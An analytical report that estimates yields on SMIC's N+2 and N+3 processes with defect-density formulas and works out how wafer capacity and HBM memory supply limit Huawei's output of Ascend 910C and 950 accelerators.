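A foreign origin is less likely, though a "5nm" Huawei chip is not necessarily made by SMIC. A social media user who took apart Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor reportedly found computing dies made on TSMC's 5nm process next to a larger die from SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Huawei's 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025). For the 950, however, Huawei would have needed a very large number of TSMC dies. Epoch AI expects 750,000 950PRs in 2026, which would take 1.5 million dies. These have a new design, so they cannot come from the stockpile of 910B dies. Washington had closed the known route to TSMC more than a year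 before production began.

The 950's dies are therefore probably made on N+3, but this is unconfirmed. A single cross-section could show which process was used, because the gates are 57 nm apart on N+3 and 63 nm apart on N+2. No public teardown of a 950 appears to have reported that measurement, and no leak or broker's note from the second half of 2026 appears to give a yield for its dies. If the gates were 63 nm apart, the reported yields of the 910B would be a better guide to the 950's yield than anything known about N+3.

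## Checking the yield figures against one another

Reported yields for SMIC's N+2 process range from about 20% for an Ascend die to 70% for a phone processor. Both figures could be right, because the Ascend die is almost five times as large. The Poisson formula converts one die's yield into another's on the same process, which gives a rough test of whether the reports can all be true.

### From Ascend dies to phone processors

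Rearranging the formula gives the defect density that a yield implies:

D0 = −ln(Y) / A

The Ascend 910B die has an area of 6.65 square centimetres, so a yield of 20% implies −ln(0.20) / 6.65 = 1.61 / 6.65, or 0.24 defects per square centimetre, where ln is the natural logarithm. The Kirin 9020 phone processor, also made on N+2, covers 1.37 square centimetres. At the same defect density, 72% of those dies would work.

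The table repeats the calculation for the other yield figures: the brokers' 30%, the Financial Times' 40% and Reuters' 50%. Its last column is for a die the size of those in the Ascend 950.

| Yield of a 665 mm² die | Implied D0 (per cm²) | Yield of a 137 mm² die | Yield of a 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 72% | 38% |
| 30% | 0.18 | 78% | 48% |
| 40% | 0.14 | 83% | 58% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 87% | 66% |

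Doubling the Ascend yield from 20% to 40% raises the phone processor yield by only 11 percentage points. Even a reliable leak about phone processor yields would therefore have to be very precise to be of much use in estimating the Ascend yield.

CSIS put yields at 20% for the 910B die and 50–70% for phone processors. Given 20% on the 910B, the formula predicts 72% on the Kirin 9020, so the two CSIS figures are roughly compatible if the phone yield was near the top of its range. A phone yield of 50% does not fit, because a process with that yield on the Kirin 9020 would yield about 3% on the 910B.

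The same test also rules out the 10% yield that some commentators gave for SMIC's first N+2 phone processor after it appeared in 2023. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) dismissed that figure as nonsense in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*. The processor measures 107 square millimetres, so a 10% yield would mean more than two defects per square centimetre. At that density, fewer than one Ascend die in a million would work.

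Patel, Ahmad and Xie heard from sources in China that N+2's defect density was "allegedly" about 0.14. This rare direct figure implies a 39% yield for the 910B die. That is hard to reconcile with the 20% reported in 2024 and 2025, since defect densities normally fall with time. The figure may have been too optimistic, or it may not account for dies that worked but were too slow or used too much power. The three analysts called such losses the more important unknown.

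### From phone processors to AI dies

Epoch AI runs the calculation in the other direction, starting from an assumed 70% yield for the Kirin 9020. That corresponds to a defect density of 0.26 per square centimetre, at which Epoch AI finds that an 800-square-millimetre die would yield 12%. By the same arithmetic, a 665-square-millimetre die would yield 18% and a 400-square-millimetre die 35%. Two news reports could therefore give SMIC's yield as 70% and 20% while describing the same process in the same month, if they refer to dies of different sizes.

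The conversion also magnifies errors. The estimated yield of 40–70% for phone-sized dies on N+3 becomes 7–35%, a fivefold range, for the Ascend 950's dies if SMIC makes them on N+3 and Huawei discards every die with a defect.

### Why the Ascend 950 has smaller dies

Huawei's logic dies shrank from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. According to Epoch AI, Huawei probably made them smaller to improve yield, because the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

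Shrinking the die is a sensible choice. At a defect density of 0.24, it raises the yield from 20% to 38%. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, roughly 143 instead of 80, so the number of good dies rises from 16 to 54. Although each die is smaller, the total area of good silicon doubles.

The smaller die could also let Huawei tolerate a worse process. The defect density could rise from 0.24 to 0.40 before the yield of a 400-square-millimetre die fell to 20%. That leeway would help in a move to N+3, with which SMIC has less experience.

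Huawei would have gained less on a process with fewer defects. The same change raises the yield only from 55% to 70% at the 0.09 defects per square centimetre that TSMC reported for N7. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for products that combine several dies, likewise finds that the most economical die size changes with the defect density, which is higher on immature processes.

McGuire instead saw the 950's lower total processing performance, compared with the 910C, as a possible sign of production trouble. The 910C reaches about 800 trillion operations per second (teraflops) in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The best version of the 950 reaches 547, according to *Ascend 910*, a reference page that summarises Huawei's technical white paper.

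The 950's smaller area explains most of this 32% fall, even allowing for N+3's higher density, and the added programming hardware may explain some of the rest. The fall can be explained without assuming that SMIC's transistors turned out slow.

The 950 is also slower than the 910C only by some measures. It supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C does not, and reaches about 1,000 teraflops at 8 bits and 2,000 at 4 bits. A customer whose model works at 8-bit precision gets roughly a quarter more speed than the 910C offers at 16 bits. Total processing performance does not reflect this gain because it multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each.

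The two readings overlap, since designing for yield makes most sense if large dies yield badly at SMIC. Epoch AI's account fits the 950's specifications better, but even if it is right, Huawei could still have struggled to make enough of the smaller dies.

The size of the Ascend 960's dies should give another clue to SMIC's yields. Huawei plans to double the 950's computing performance, and Epoch AI expects it to use N+3 again, so most of the gain will probably have to come from more silicon. If Huawei uses four dies of about 400 square millimetres, that would suggest it still wants to avoid large dies. At a defect density of 0.26, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would be perfect, so using two of about that size would suggest that Huawei expects far fewer defects.

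### Where the simple formula misleads

*Chiplet Actuary* (2022), another cost model, allows for clustered defects with a different formula:

Y = (1 + A × D0 / c)^(−c)

The cluster parameter c is small when defects bunch together. As c grows, the result approaches that of the Poisson formula. *Floorplet* (2023), which models the layout and cost of multi-die chips, gives 10 as a typical value for 7nm processes. With c at 10, a 20% yield for the Ascend die corresponds to 70% for the Kirin 9020, compared with 72% under the Poisson formula. With much stronger clustering, at c = 2, it corresponds to 64%. Both 70% and 64% fall within CSIS's range for phone processors.

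Clustering changes the implied defect density much more. A 20% yield implies a defect density of 0.24 under the Poisson formula, 0.26 with c at 10 and 0.37 with c at 2. A defect density is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula used to calculate it.

Faults that occur regardless of die size, such as misaligned layers, also distort the conversion. If they destroy a tenth of all dies, a 20% yield for the Ascend die corresponds to 66% for the phone processor. This would also reconcile CSIS's two figures.

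Phone processors and AI dies may also have different defect densities on the same process. By 2019, TSMC had begun reporting defect density separately for mobile chips and for high-performance dies of 250 square millimetres or more, according to WikiChip Fuse. The two kinds of product can differ in layout and in the transistors they use. SMIC has published neither figure, so outsiders cannot correct for the difference.

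Yield figures also leave out the silicon lost at the wafer's edge, where whole dies do not fit. About 450 phone processors cover 87% of a wafer, while 80 Ascend dies cover only 75%. Comparing yields alone therefore slightly understates the disadvantage of a large die. Whole dies near the edge also often have lower yields, because deposition and etching are less even there.

### Dies sold with some cores switched off

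The formula counts only perfect dies, so it leaves out those that Huawei can sell with a few computing cores disabled.

CSET found models of the 910B with between 20 and 25 active cores, while the original 910 had up to 32. It suggested that either the 910B still had 32 cores and low yields forced Huawei to disable many of them, or Huawei had designed a die with fewer. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reports that photographs of the die appear to show 25 cores, which favours the second explanation.

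The first version of the top model, the 910B1, required all 25 cores to be working. CSET believes that Huawei later lowered the requirement to 24, which allowed it to use dies with one defective core. CSET's figures imply that the 910B3 and 910B4 each have 20 active cores, so they can use dies with up to five defective ones. The 910B4 also has half the memory and runs at a lower clock speed, which lets Huawei use slower dies. Some of these cheaper models may contain working cores that Huawei disabled to offer a range of prices.

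CSET's measurements of the original 910 allow a rough estimate of the effect. Its 32 cores took up about 40% of the die. Suppose the cores fill the same share of the 910B, a defect in a core disables only that core, and a defect anywhere else ruins the die. If defects land at random and 20% of dies have none, the usable share is:

| Cores that must work | Usable dies |
|---|---|
| All 25 | 20% |
| At least 24 | 33% |
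| At least 20 | 38% |

Allowing one dead core gives most of the benefit of allowing several, because few dies have several dead cores and no fatal defect elsewhere. The last figure is close to the Financial Times' 40%. If that 40% was the share of usable dies, it implies a defect density of 0.23. CSIS's 20% for perfect dies implies 0.24, so the two yield figures are compatible.

If CSIS's "fully functional" dies included those with 24 working cores, the defect density would be about 0.34 and the Kirin 9020's yield would be 63%, which is also within CSIS's range.

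The real proportions may differ. Huawei enlarged the 910B's shared cache from 32 to 192 megabytes, which may leave a smaller share of the die for cores. But designers usually give large caches spare rows, so Huawei can probably repair many defects there. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) handles such questions by simulating random failures in each part of a chip. Simulating an Ascend die properly would require its layout and repair scheme, neither of which is public.

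Huawei sells partly disabled 950s as well. The accelerator has 36 cores across its two dies, and *Ascend 910* lists versions of the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 cores. The 950PR comes only with 32 or 28, so no 950PR requires two perfect dies. The 28-core version also has an eighth less memory, which may let Huawei use dies with a faulty memory connection.

An early 950PR product, the Atlas 350 card, uses the 28-core version. It delivers 1.56 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, below the 2 quadrillion on Huawei's roadmap. Low yields could explain the shortfall, but so could the power and cooling limits of a plug-in card without its own fan.

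Under the same assumptions as for the 910B, switching off bad cores would raise the 950's yield range from 7–35% to about 20–54%. Even the lower end is at least as high as the yield CSIS reported for perfect 910B dies.

### How SMIC compares with TSMC

TSMC's published defect densities show how far SMIC is behind TSMC. The table uses the Poisson formula to convert each density into the yield of a 665-square-millimetre die, counting only defect-free dies.

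| Process | D0 (per cm²) | Basis | Yield at 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7, 2019 | 0.09 | TSMC, via Cutress | 55% |
| TSMC N7, 2020 | 0.11 | Implied by CSIS's 41.5% for Nvidia's 826 mm² die | 49% |
| TSMC N5, August 2020 | 0.10–0.11 | TSMC, via Cutress | 48–51% |
| TSMC N6, 2023 | About 0.07 | Patel, Ahmad and Xie | 63% |
| SMIC N+2, 2023 | About 0.14 | Sources of Patel, Ahmad and Xie | 39% |
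| SMIC N+2, early 2025 | 0.24 | Implied by CSIS's 20% | 20% |

The first two rows agree well, though CSIS's 41.5% is so precise that it may come from a formula. Floorplet also gives 0.09 for 7nm, but this may be TSMC's number again.

Cutress writes that a defect density below 0.5 per square centimetre is usually good. SMIC does well by that standard, but a density of 0.5 would leave fewer than 4% of Ascend dies free of defects.

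The comparison also depends on how long each process had been in production. TSMC reached a defect density of 0.09 within three quarters of starting volume production, and its N7 family continued to improve after that, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. By early 2025, SMIC had been selling N+2 phone processors for about six quarters. If CSIS's figure is right, SMIC's defect density was then more than two and a half times what TSMC's had been after three quarters.

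This makes Morgan Stanley's forecast of a 70% yield for the 910B by 2027 look ambitious. If the bank meant perfect dies, SMIC would need a defect density of 0.05, lower than any TSMC figure in the table. If it meant usable dies, about 0.09 would be enough under the assumptions above, but SMIC would still have to match what TSMC achieved on N7 in 2019.

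## From SMIC wafers to finished accelerators

Estimating accelerator output from the die yield also requires knowing the number of wafers SMIC runs for Huawei, the packaging losses and the memory supply. Outsiders know these quantities about as poorly as they know the yield.

### The output formula

If Huawei has enough memory, the number of accelerators it can finish is

accelerators per month = W × s × n × Y × P / k

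W is the number of advanced wafers SMIC starts each month, and s is the share of them that carries Ascend dies. Each wafer holds n dies, of which a fraction Y work. Each accelerator needs k logic dies, and a fraction P of the assembled accelerators survive packaging. Memory supply also limits how many accelerators can be finished.

A wafer holds about 80 910C dies, and each accelerator uses two. A die yield of 30%, halfway between CSIS's figure and the Financial Times', gives 24 good dies per wafer. That is enough for 12 accelerators, of which nine work if the packaging yield is 75%. At that rate, 7,000 wafers a month produce about 0.76 million 910Cs a year, and 20,000 wafers a month produce about 2.2 million.

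The table gives the output in millions of 910Cs a year for other combinations.

| Wafers a month for the 910C | 20% die yield | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 7,000 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| 12,000 | 0.86 | 1.30 | 1.73 | 2.16 |
| 20,000 | 1.44 | 2.16 | 2.88 | 3.60 |

Doubling either the yield or the number of wafers doubles output, but the number of wafers is more uncertain. Credible estimates of the 910B die's yield in early 2025 differ by a factor of two, while estimates of the wafers SMIC gives to Ascend range from a few thousand a month to 20,000. SMIC's management can also decide to give Ascend more wafers, though SMIC would then make fewer phone processors. At 7,000 wafers a month, raising the yield from 30% to 40% would add about 250,000 accelerators a year, as would adding 2,300 wafers a month at a 30% yield.

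The formula can also be used to check published claims. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". That many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, including defective ones, so they probably meant millions per year. CSIS calculates that 50,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield would give enough good dies for 400,000 910Cs a month. That calculation is correct, and packaging losses would reduce the output to 3.6 million 910Cs a year. However, CSIS thinks SMIC is unlikely to give Ascend all of its 7nm capacity.

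### How many advanced wafers SMIC can run

In early 2025 SMIC was running 20,000 wafers a month at 7nm and aiming for 50,000 by the end of the year, according to CSIS. CSIS's sources said that SMIC had enough lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month across its 14nm and more advanced lines, but lacked American tools for etching, deposition and inspection.

Later estimates disagree by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7nm and denser processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and called that estimate conservative. The bank Morgan Stanley expected much less, according to *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips*. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that China was producing fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's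 *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

| Estimate | Published | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | March 2025 | SMIC, 7nm | 20,000, with a target of 50,000 by the end of 2025 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | SMIC, 7nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley | October 2025 | 7nm and below | 22,000 in 2025, 42,000 in 2026 |
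| Nikkei | February 2026 | China, 7nm- and 5nm-class | Under 20,000 |

Part of the gap may come from the difference between capacity and production. A factory can own the machines for 45,000 wafers a month and run far fewer because one type of tool is missing. According to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that SMIC had bought some key equipment early but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so the machines might not form production lines in 2026. He did not say which processes this affected. Morgan Stanley was more optimistic, writing that Chinese toolmakers had replaced the imported equipment that used to hold back advanced production.

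The Swiss bank UBS gives figures of 30,000–50,000 wafers a month for 2025 and 50,000–60,000 or more for 2026, but its note refers to the "capacity expansion" of several "advanced" fabs. Tom's Hardware takes this to include processes as old as 28nm. If so, SMIC's 7nm capacity would be considerably smaller.

Morgan Stanley's 42,000 wafers a month is a reasonable middle figure for 2026. However, annual output depends on average capacity over the year rather than capacity in December. A factory that grows steadily from 22,000 to 42,000 wafers a month during a year averages about 32,000. Wafers also take months to become accelerators, so those started in autumn mostly count towards the next year's accelerator output.

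### Who gets the wafers

Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to use 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips in 2025, nearly a third of the bank's estimate of capacity. It forecast at most 18,000 by 2027, according to Zafar. At 18,000 wafers a month, and with yield rising from 30% to 70% as the bank also forecast, output would increase sixfold, to about 4.5 million 910Cs a year if there were enough memory. Extra wafers and better yield contribute almost equally to that increase.

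Phone processors are the main use competing with AI chips for SMIC's wafers. At a 50% yield, 20 million N+3 phone processors a year would take about 7,400 wafers a month, as many as Morgan Stanley assigned to AI chips. SMIC does not have to supply the whole Chinese phone market, because Xiaomi and Oppo can still have their phone chips made at TSMC. Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei could therefore make fewer phone processors without China running short of them.

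Other AI chip designers want the same wafers as Huawei. According to TrendForce, SMIC's N+2 process has become the standard choice for Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX and the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than China's ability to design chips.

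Cambricon, probably Huawei's strongest domestic rival, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* points out that SMIC could give Cambricon more wafers only by taking them from other important customers. If each Cambricon chip used as much good silicon as a 910C, the target would require about 4,600 wafers a month.

Huawei is well placed to win this contest. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei's size and influence with the Chinese government give it more leverage over SMIC than any other customer has, enough to restrict what its rivals receive. Ascend's share therefore depends largely on how Huawei values accelerators against phones, and that preference could change within months.

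### Packaging losses

CSIS's packaging yield of 75% is for the 910C in early 2025. Epoch AI assumes 80% for both the 910B and the 910C in its model. Using 80% makes little difference, giving nine or ten accelerators per wafer instead of nine. No packaging yield for the 950 seems to be public.

An accelerator that fails in packaging may waste eight stacks of HBM. When HBM is the scarce component, raising packaging yield therefore increases output, while raising die yield does not. Raising packaging yield from 75% to 80% produces about 7% more accelerators from the same supply of HBM.

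### The memory ceiling

Each 910C carries eight 16 GB stacks of HBM and each 910B carries four, so both need four stacks per logic die. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million foreign stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Seven million of the Samsung stacks arrived in the month after the United States announced its HBM controls in December 2024, before it began enforcing them. The 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs before packaging losses, or about 1.2 million after.

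Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of this memory, or 10.4 million stacks, enough for 2.6 million dies. By most estimates, TSMC alone had supplied Huawei with about 2.9 million dies. If both figures are right, the foreign memory would have run out before the TSMC-made dies did. In that case, whether SMIC's yield was 10% or 60% in 2024 and 2025 would have had little effect on how many accelerators Huawei shipped.

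The gap between 2.6 and 2.9 million is small, and smuggled memory may have closed it. Still, Chinese officials' requests in trade talks in 2025 also suggest that memory was scarcer than logic. According to Patel and colleagues, the officials asked Washington to relax its restrictions on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography tools.

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects it to last into 2026. Much of the disagreement comes from how many accelerators each counts. Patel and colleagues' shipment figures for 2024 and 2025 imply that Huawei needed about 2.6 million dies, including those lost in packaging, and therefore about 10.5 million HBM stacks, nearly all of its assumed share.

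Epoch AI starts counting only in late 2024 and subtracts the memory used in roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. At a packaging yield of 80%, these chips used 7.6 million memory stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. At CSIS's yield of 75%, Huawei would have already used more stacks and would lose more of the rest in packaging, leaving enough for only about 215,000.

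Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei obtained enough smuggled HBM for about 150,000 accelerators in 2025, which raises Epoch's 2026 forecast for the 910C to 430,000. It infers the smuggling from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls the estimate highly speculative.

### HBM supply in late 2026

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei depends on smuggling and on two Chinese producers, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and the smaller XMC. CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

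Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM will rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. This delay and the gradual increase in wafers cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM to a quarter of what a simpler calculation would give. Epoch AI then assigns Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and arrives at an estimate of 240,000 950DTs.

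Recent news makes even that number look high. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a more advanced generation than the HBM2E in Huawei's stockpile. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that in late October CXMT was planning to start limited production within two months, at a yield of only 20–30%. Reuters' sources put the yield of market leader SK Hynix at about 70%.

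HBM is hard to make partly because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer had a 90% chance of surviving, 43% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 28% of twelve-layer stacks would. This may be why Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship the 950DT with 96 GB this year. It thinks the 96 GB version uses four eight-layer stacks, while the 144 GB version needs four twelve-layer stacks.

*China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November, and that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming a supplier. The 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expected would take about 1.2 million stacks, including packaging losses, which would be volume production. Huawei may be making fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI expected, relying more on foreign memory, or buying from a Chinese producer whose output has gone unnoticed.

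Prices suggest that the memory shortage is real. Chinese chipmakers have been buying HBM through unofficial channels at up to several times the normal price, according to Reuters. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that by September Huawei had raised the indicated price of the 950DT by 20–50% in two months, and that Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had made similar increases. The sources attributed the increases to the memory shortage. The increases alone could not have shown that memory was the cause, because a shortage of SMIC wafers would also have raised prices across the industry.

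Huawei acknowledged at its September conference that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Xu said capacity was too tight even for customers in China, according to the Taiwanese outlet SETN (*中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市*, 2026). Huawei also cut the planned size of its Ascend 960 supernode from 15,488 accelerators to 4,096, which an expert cited by SETN attributes to shortages of production capacity and HBM. The cut is weak evidence of either shortage, because customers can buy several smaller systems, and a network of 15,488 accelerators is difficult to build even with plenty of chips.

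If Epoch AI's five-month delay applies, HBM3E from wafers that CXMT starts in December would reach finished accelerators only around May 2027. By then Huawei plans to be selling the 960DT, which carries 288 GB, three times as much as the smaller 950DT. The same amount of memory will therefore supply only a third as many accelerators.

### Why logic yield matters again for the 950PR

The 950PR avoids this ceiling if, as Epoch AI believes, it uses memory similar to LPDDR instead of HBM. CXMT was already making enough LPDDR in early 2026 for hundreds of thousands of 950PRs, according to Epoch AI. The number of good logic dies would then be a more likely limit.

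A wafer holds about 143 of the 950's smaller dies, and each accelerator needs two. The next table shows how many wafers SMIC would have to run each month to make the 750,000 950PRs that Epoch AI expects in 2026, and to make all 1.07 million 950s, including those with HBM. It assumes a packaging yield of 75% and uses the low and high ends of the die yields estimated earlier for N+3, which were 7–35% for perfect dies and 20–54% for usable ones.

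| Die yield | Working 950s per wafer | Wafers a month for 750,000 950PRs | Wafers a month for all 1.07 million 950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4 | 16,700 | 23,800 |
| 20% | 11 | 5,800 | 8,300 |
| 35% | 19 | 3,300 | 4,800 |
| 54% | 29 | 2,200 | 3,100 |

At a 20% yield, SMIC would need 8,300 wafers a month for the Ascend 950s, a large but plausible number for a process it also uses for Huawei's best phone processors. At 7%, it would need more advanced wafers than Nikkei thought all of China was producing in early 2026. Huawei would be unlikely to plan a product line around a 7% yield, and switching off faulty cores should keep the yield well above that.

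TrendForce estimates yields of around 20% on N+3 and its successor, N+4, and attributes them to heavy use of multi-patterning. It does not give a die size. If the estimate were for phone processors, fewer than 1% of the 950's dies would be free of defects, which is very hard to reconcile with the clusters of 950s already in use. The estimate is much more believable for dies the size of the 950's.

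With 5,000 wafers a month, raising the die yield from 20% to 35% would increase annual 950PR output from about 640,000 to 1.1 million. The same improvement on the 910C would only have left more dies without memory.

Huawei cannot replace every HBM accelerator with a 950PR, though. Patel and colleagues consider LPDDR unsuitable for training leading language models with reinforcement learning or serving them at large scale. Huawei intends the 950PR only for prefill, so without enough 950DTs to generate the answers, customers may not want many more 950PRs.

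### When SMIC's yield limits output

An accelerator with HBM has a break-even die yield, above which further improvement adds no units because memory runs out first. If Huawei has memory for 430,000 910Cs in 2026 and SMIC supplies 7,000 wafers a month, the break-even yield is about 17%, which SMIC probably exceeds already. At 3,000 wafers a month it would be about 40%, and yield could easily limit output. Any TSMC-made dies still in stock lower these thresholds.

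A better yield can raise Huawei's total output even when memory supply limits 950DT production, because Huawei can put the dies it has no HBM for into 950PRs, which use the same die. It could not do this with the 910C, whose surplus dies had to wait for HBM.

SMIC could make up for a low yield by running more wafers if it has enough capacity. At a 30% yield, 430,000 910Cs would take about 4,000 wafers a month. The 950s would take another 8,300 at a 20% yield, bringing Ascend's total to about 12,300. If phone processors take 7,400 and Cambricon 4,600, SMIC would need about 24,000 wafers a month, well below the capacity estimates of 42,000 from Morgan Stanley and 60,000 from Patel and colleagues. These figures suggest that SMIC has enough capacity overall, but it would also need enough on N+3 in particular, and no separate estimate of that seems to be public.

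If SMIC were still running fewer than 20,000 wafers, it would not have enough for both accelerators and phone processors, and every percentage point of yield would matter for both. Nikkei's figure probably understates what SMIC could run by late 2026, because the company has had most of a year to add equipment. But Zhao's remarks suggest that SMIC may have added it more slowly than Patel and colleagues expected.

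In late 2026, the most likely constraint on output is HBM for the 910C and 950DT, and SMIC's yield and capacity for the 950PR, to the extent that customers want more of these chips. Epoch AI assumes, rather than demonstrates, that HBM is the binding constraint through 2028, and notes that its figures are upper limits if logic or packaging turns out to be scarcer.

Logic dies could become more of a constraint as CXMT expands. The forecast Epoch AI uses has CXMT's HBM wafers rising from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. If CXMT also matched SK Hynix's 70% stacking yield, it would get two to three and a half times as many working stacks from each wafer as it does now. Huawei would then need far more good dies from SMIC, especially if it also puts more silicon into each accelerator, as its plan to double performance with the 960 probably requires.

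## How many Ascend accelerators Huawei makes

Huawei does not publish how many accelerators it makes. Outside estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000, and forecasts for 2026 range from 250,000 to "a few million". The figures vary because some sources count dies while others count accelerators, and some count what Huawei could make while others count what it finished. The 2026 forecasts also depend on how much memory Huawei can get. Different views of SMIC's yield explain little of the spread.

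### The published totals

Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, gave the lowest figure for 2025 at a House of Representatives hearing on 12 June 2025, *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025). The fullest account of Huawei's own plans is Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story from September 2025 that cites people familiar with the matter. The highest figure for 2026 is an estimate by US officials that Bloomberg reported in December 2025. The House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted it in a letter questioning the sale of Nvidia's H200 accelerator to China.

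| Year | Total | Source and date | What it counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200,000 | Financial Times, February 2025 | 910Bs made | Two unnamed people |
| 2024 | 507,000 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Accelerators shipped | Supply-chain model |
| 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Kessler, June 2025 | Ascend production capacity | Government assessment, method unpublished |
| 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | McGuire, December 2025 | AI chips made | Sources familiar with Huawei's plans |
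| 2025 | 400,000 | Financial Times, February 2025 | 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs planned | Two unnamed people |
| 2025 | 700,000 or more | Mizuho, by May 2025 | Accelerators shipped | Broker's estimate |
| 2025 | Up to 1 million dies | Bloomberg, via Gulf News, September 2025 | Dies, including inventory | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Accelerators shipped | Supply-chain model |
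| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI, 2026 | Accelerators produced | Research institute's estimate |
| 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 | McGuire, December 2025 | 910Cs produced | Median and high scenarios |
| 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 910Cs using Chinese HBM alone | Memory supply model |
| 2026 | Up to 1.6 million dies | Bloomberg, via Gulf News, September 2025 | Dies, including inventory | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
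| 2026 | "A few million" | US officials, via the House Select Committee on China, December 2025 | 910C production capacity | Government assessment |
| 2026 | 1 million or 2 million | McGuire, December 2025 | Half 910Cs, half 950s | Median and high scenarios |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Wall Street Journal, via Epoch AI, 2026 | Accelerators shipped | Huawei's expectation |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI, 2026 | Accelerators produced | Sum of separate memory supplies |
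| 2027 | 2 million or 4 million | McGuire, December 2025 | 950s produced | Median and high scenarios |

McGuire also says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000–300,000 finished accelerators for 2025. That conflicts with the firm's September report, in which Patel and colleagues gave 805,000 for 2025 and expected a fall to about 300,000 in 2026. McGuire may have used another SemiAnalysis publication or attached the figure to the wrong year.

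### What the Commerce Department's 200,000 counted

At the hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga asked whether the figure of 200,000 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had recently given was a formal government projection, and whether it covered Huawei or all Chinese AI chips (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Kessler answered that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", as quoted in the Reuters story *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*.

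That figure is a ceiling on what Huawei could make, but later accounts changed it. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000", leaving out the "or below". Six months later, McGuire wrote that the department had expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, which turned the ceiling for Huawei into a forecast for the whole country, where several other companies also make AI chips.

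Neither Zafar nor the Reuters story reports whether Kessler's figure included accelerators with TSMC-made dies. If it did, it was far too low, because TSMC's 2.9 million dies were enough for more than a million 910Cs, and Huawei had stockpiled foreign memory for them. Patel and colleagues called a reported total of 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

If Kessler meant only accelerators with SMIC-made dies, 200,000 is plausible. At CSIS's die yield of 20% and packaging yield of 75%, each wafer gives six working 910Cs. Making 200,000 would take about 2,800 wafers a month, a seventh of the 7nm output that CSIS reported for SMIC. The Financial Times' figure of 200,000 for 2024 may also count only accelerators with SMIC-made dies.

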